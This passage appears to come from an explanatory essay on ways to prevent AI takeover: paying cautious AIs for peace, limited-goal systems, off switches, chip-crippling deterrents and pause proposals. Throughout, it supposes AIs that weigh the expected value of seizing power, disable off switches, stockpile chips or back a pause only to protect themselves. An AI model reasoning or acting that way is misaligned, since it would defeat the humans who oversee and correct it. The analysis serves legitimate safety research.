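If the AI weren't cautious about risk, such offers would have to be enormous. An AI that valued every dollar equally would value a certain $1 million the same as a 50% chance of $2 million. MacAskill puts the world economy at roughly a quadrillion dollars, so a 50% chance of taking it over would be worth $500 trillion to that AI.

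Now suppose that the AI values money by its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase matters equally, and that a failed takeover would leave it with one dollar. If its chance of success is p, it prefers any certain payment larger than

(10¹⁵)ᵖ dollars

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Price of peace if every dollar counts equally | Price of peace for the cautious AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 trillion | $1.41 |
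| 50% | $500 trillion | $32 million |
| 90% | $900 trillion | $32 trillion |
| 99% | $990 trillion | $708 trillion |

A company could easily afford to buy off a cautious AI with an even chance of winning, but if the AI were nearly certain to win, its caution would barely lower the price. MacAskill says he has fairly early AIs in mind, not a "godlike superintelligence" that could take over whenever it liked.

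The AI would also have to believe the offer. It can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and everything it sees may be under the company's control. MacAskill points out that it might wonder whether the offer was a trap that testers had already run 10,000 times. He thinks people could make a lot of progress on both problems. But honest offers would be harder to believe if developers also made fake ones, and developers have good reasons to keep testing models with invented situations.

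Caution could even backfire. A cautious AI that doubted it would be paid might seize the money to be sure of having it, just as the widget-maker took control of its suppliers to make its output more predictable. So the training would have to make the AI cautious about rebelling as well as about being poor.

### Systems that stop when the job is done

An AI with very limited goals could also be safe, because it would have little reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. This protection doesn't depend on anyone being able to retaliate, so it could last however powerful the AI became. Limited goals do less to prevent side effects. A system told to clear a harbour of algae by Friday might also kill the fish, even if it had no goals beyond that day.

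The main objection to relying on such systems is that they leave much undone. Conitzer's bridge-builders are loyal and modest, and their ants die of a disease that more ambitious humans could have cured. If people faced an engineered virus, they would want a system that could investigate it, develop a treatment and get it to everyone, and each of these steps makes the task less limited. Yudkowsky points out that a modest system also does nothing to stop somebody else from building an ambitious one.

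The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a compromise, a "Scientist AI". Conitzer discusses it as a detailed version of an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. He asks whether such a system would try to get more computing power to improve its answers, and whether somebody would eventually give in and let it act on the world directly. The second seems harder to prevent, because if a system could describe a cure but not make it, there would be great pressure to give it access to a laboratory.

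### Keeping the gap small

If people could keep AIs from becoming much more powerful than humans, they could still resist whatever an AI tried to do to them. This would help against all three dangers, since people could stop an AI from taking their land or heating the planet. It would also answer Sparrow's concern, because an AI that people could reliably check wouldn't dominate them.

People would have to stop early, while the AI would still probably lose a fight, because its motive to attack is strongest when it can win but can't yet contain them easily.

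Humans could also narrow the gap themselves. Salib and Goldstein point out that an off switch for AIs needn't be perfect to be useful. In their first game, an AI gets 3,000 from peace and 5,000 from attacking people who aren't expecting it. If a switch had more than a 40% chance of stopping the attack and leaving the AI with nothing, the AI would do better to keep the peace.

They also suggest a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. Losing the chips would harm people much less than the AI, since most everyday computing runs on simpler ones. Both devices become less effective as the gap in power grows, because a stronger AI would be better at disabling the switch and could stockpile chips or build its own factories. People would also have to trust whoever controlled the trigger.

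The simplest way to keep the gap in power small is not to build far more powerful AI, at least until somebody knows how to make it safe. Salib and Goldstein say a legal ban might be wise if it were feasible, but they see political, strategic and practical obstacles. A country that stopped would worry that its rivals hadn't. An agreement to stop would have to hold everywhere for as long as the danger lasted, and one laboratory's violation could be enough to end it.

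*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people who want to press ahead with superintelligence are thinking on the wrong timescale, since humanity could wait a thousand years for it. Some of them answer that we need advanced AI soon to protect us from other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. The essay replies that nearly all the dangers over that period are of our own making, and that a world able to agree on a lasting pause could probably deal with those too. But preventing an engineered pandemic may be harder than enforcing a pause, because someone could make a virus in a small laboratory, while a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is difficult to hide.

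The essay is less persuasive about people who are alive now. A patient with a fatal illness might gain decades from medicine that a superintelligence could invent, and would not live to see the end of a thousand-year pause. The essay responds that such people could have their bodies frozen for later revival, and that because hardly anybody does, few can really take this argument against a pause seriously. But a patient may decline because they doubt that freezing works. One reader raises this doubt in the comments, adding that nobody has yet revived a frozen mouse.

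The first AIs about as capable as people might also want a pause. According to the essay, they would face the same problem we do, since a superintelligence might not share their goals either. If they were influential enough, they might prevent anyone from building one for decades. One reader thinks this unlikely and expects any such AI to favour going faster. An indifferent AI that did support a pause would be protecting itself rather than us, and might drop the pause as soon as it knew how to build a superintelligence that shared its goals.

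Whoever enforced a ban would also become very powerful. MacAskill told Wiblin that some people who worry about human extinction want to concentrate power in very few actors, perhaps just one, to get through the dangerous period. He thinks this view isn't insane, but he disagrees with it because the people who rise to supreme power are often cruel and nobody can correct them once they have it. He has sketched an international project, led mainly by democracies, to build superintelligence, which he offers mostly as a safer alternative to a project run by the United States alone.

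If each of five countries had an independent 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship, the chance that all five would become one is only about 1 in 3,000. In practice the chances wouldn't be fully independent, since the same technology could tempt all five governments at once. But even if some became dictatorships, the others could still object and would have the means to back up their objections.
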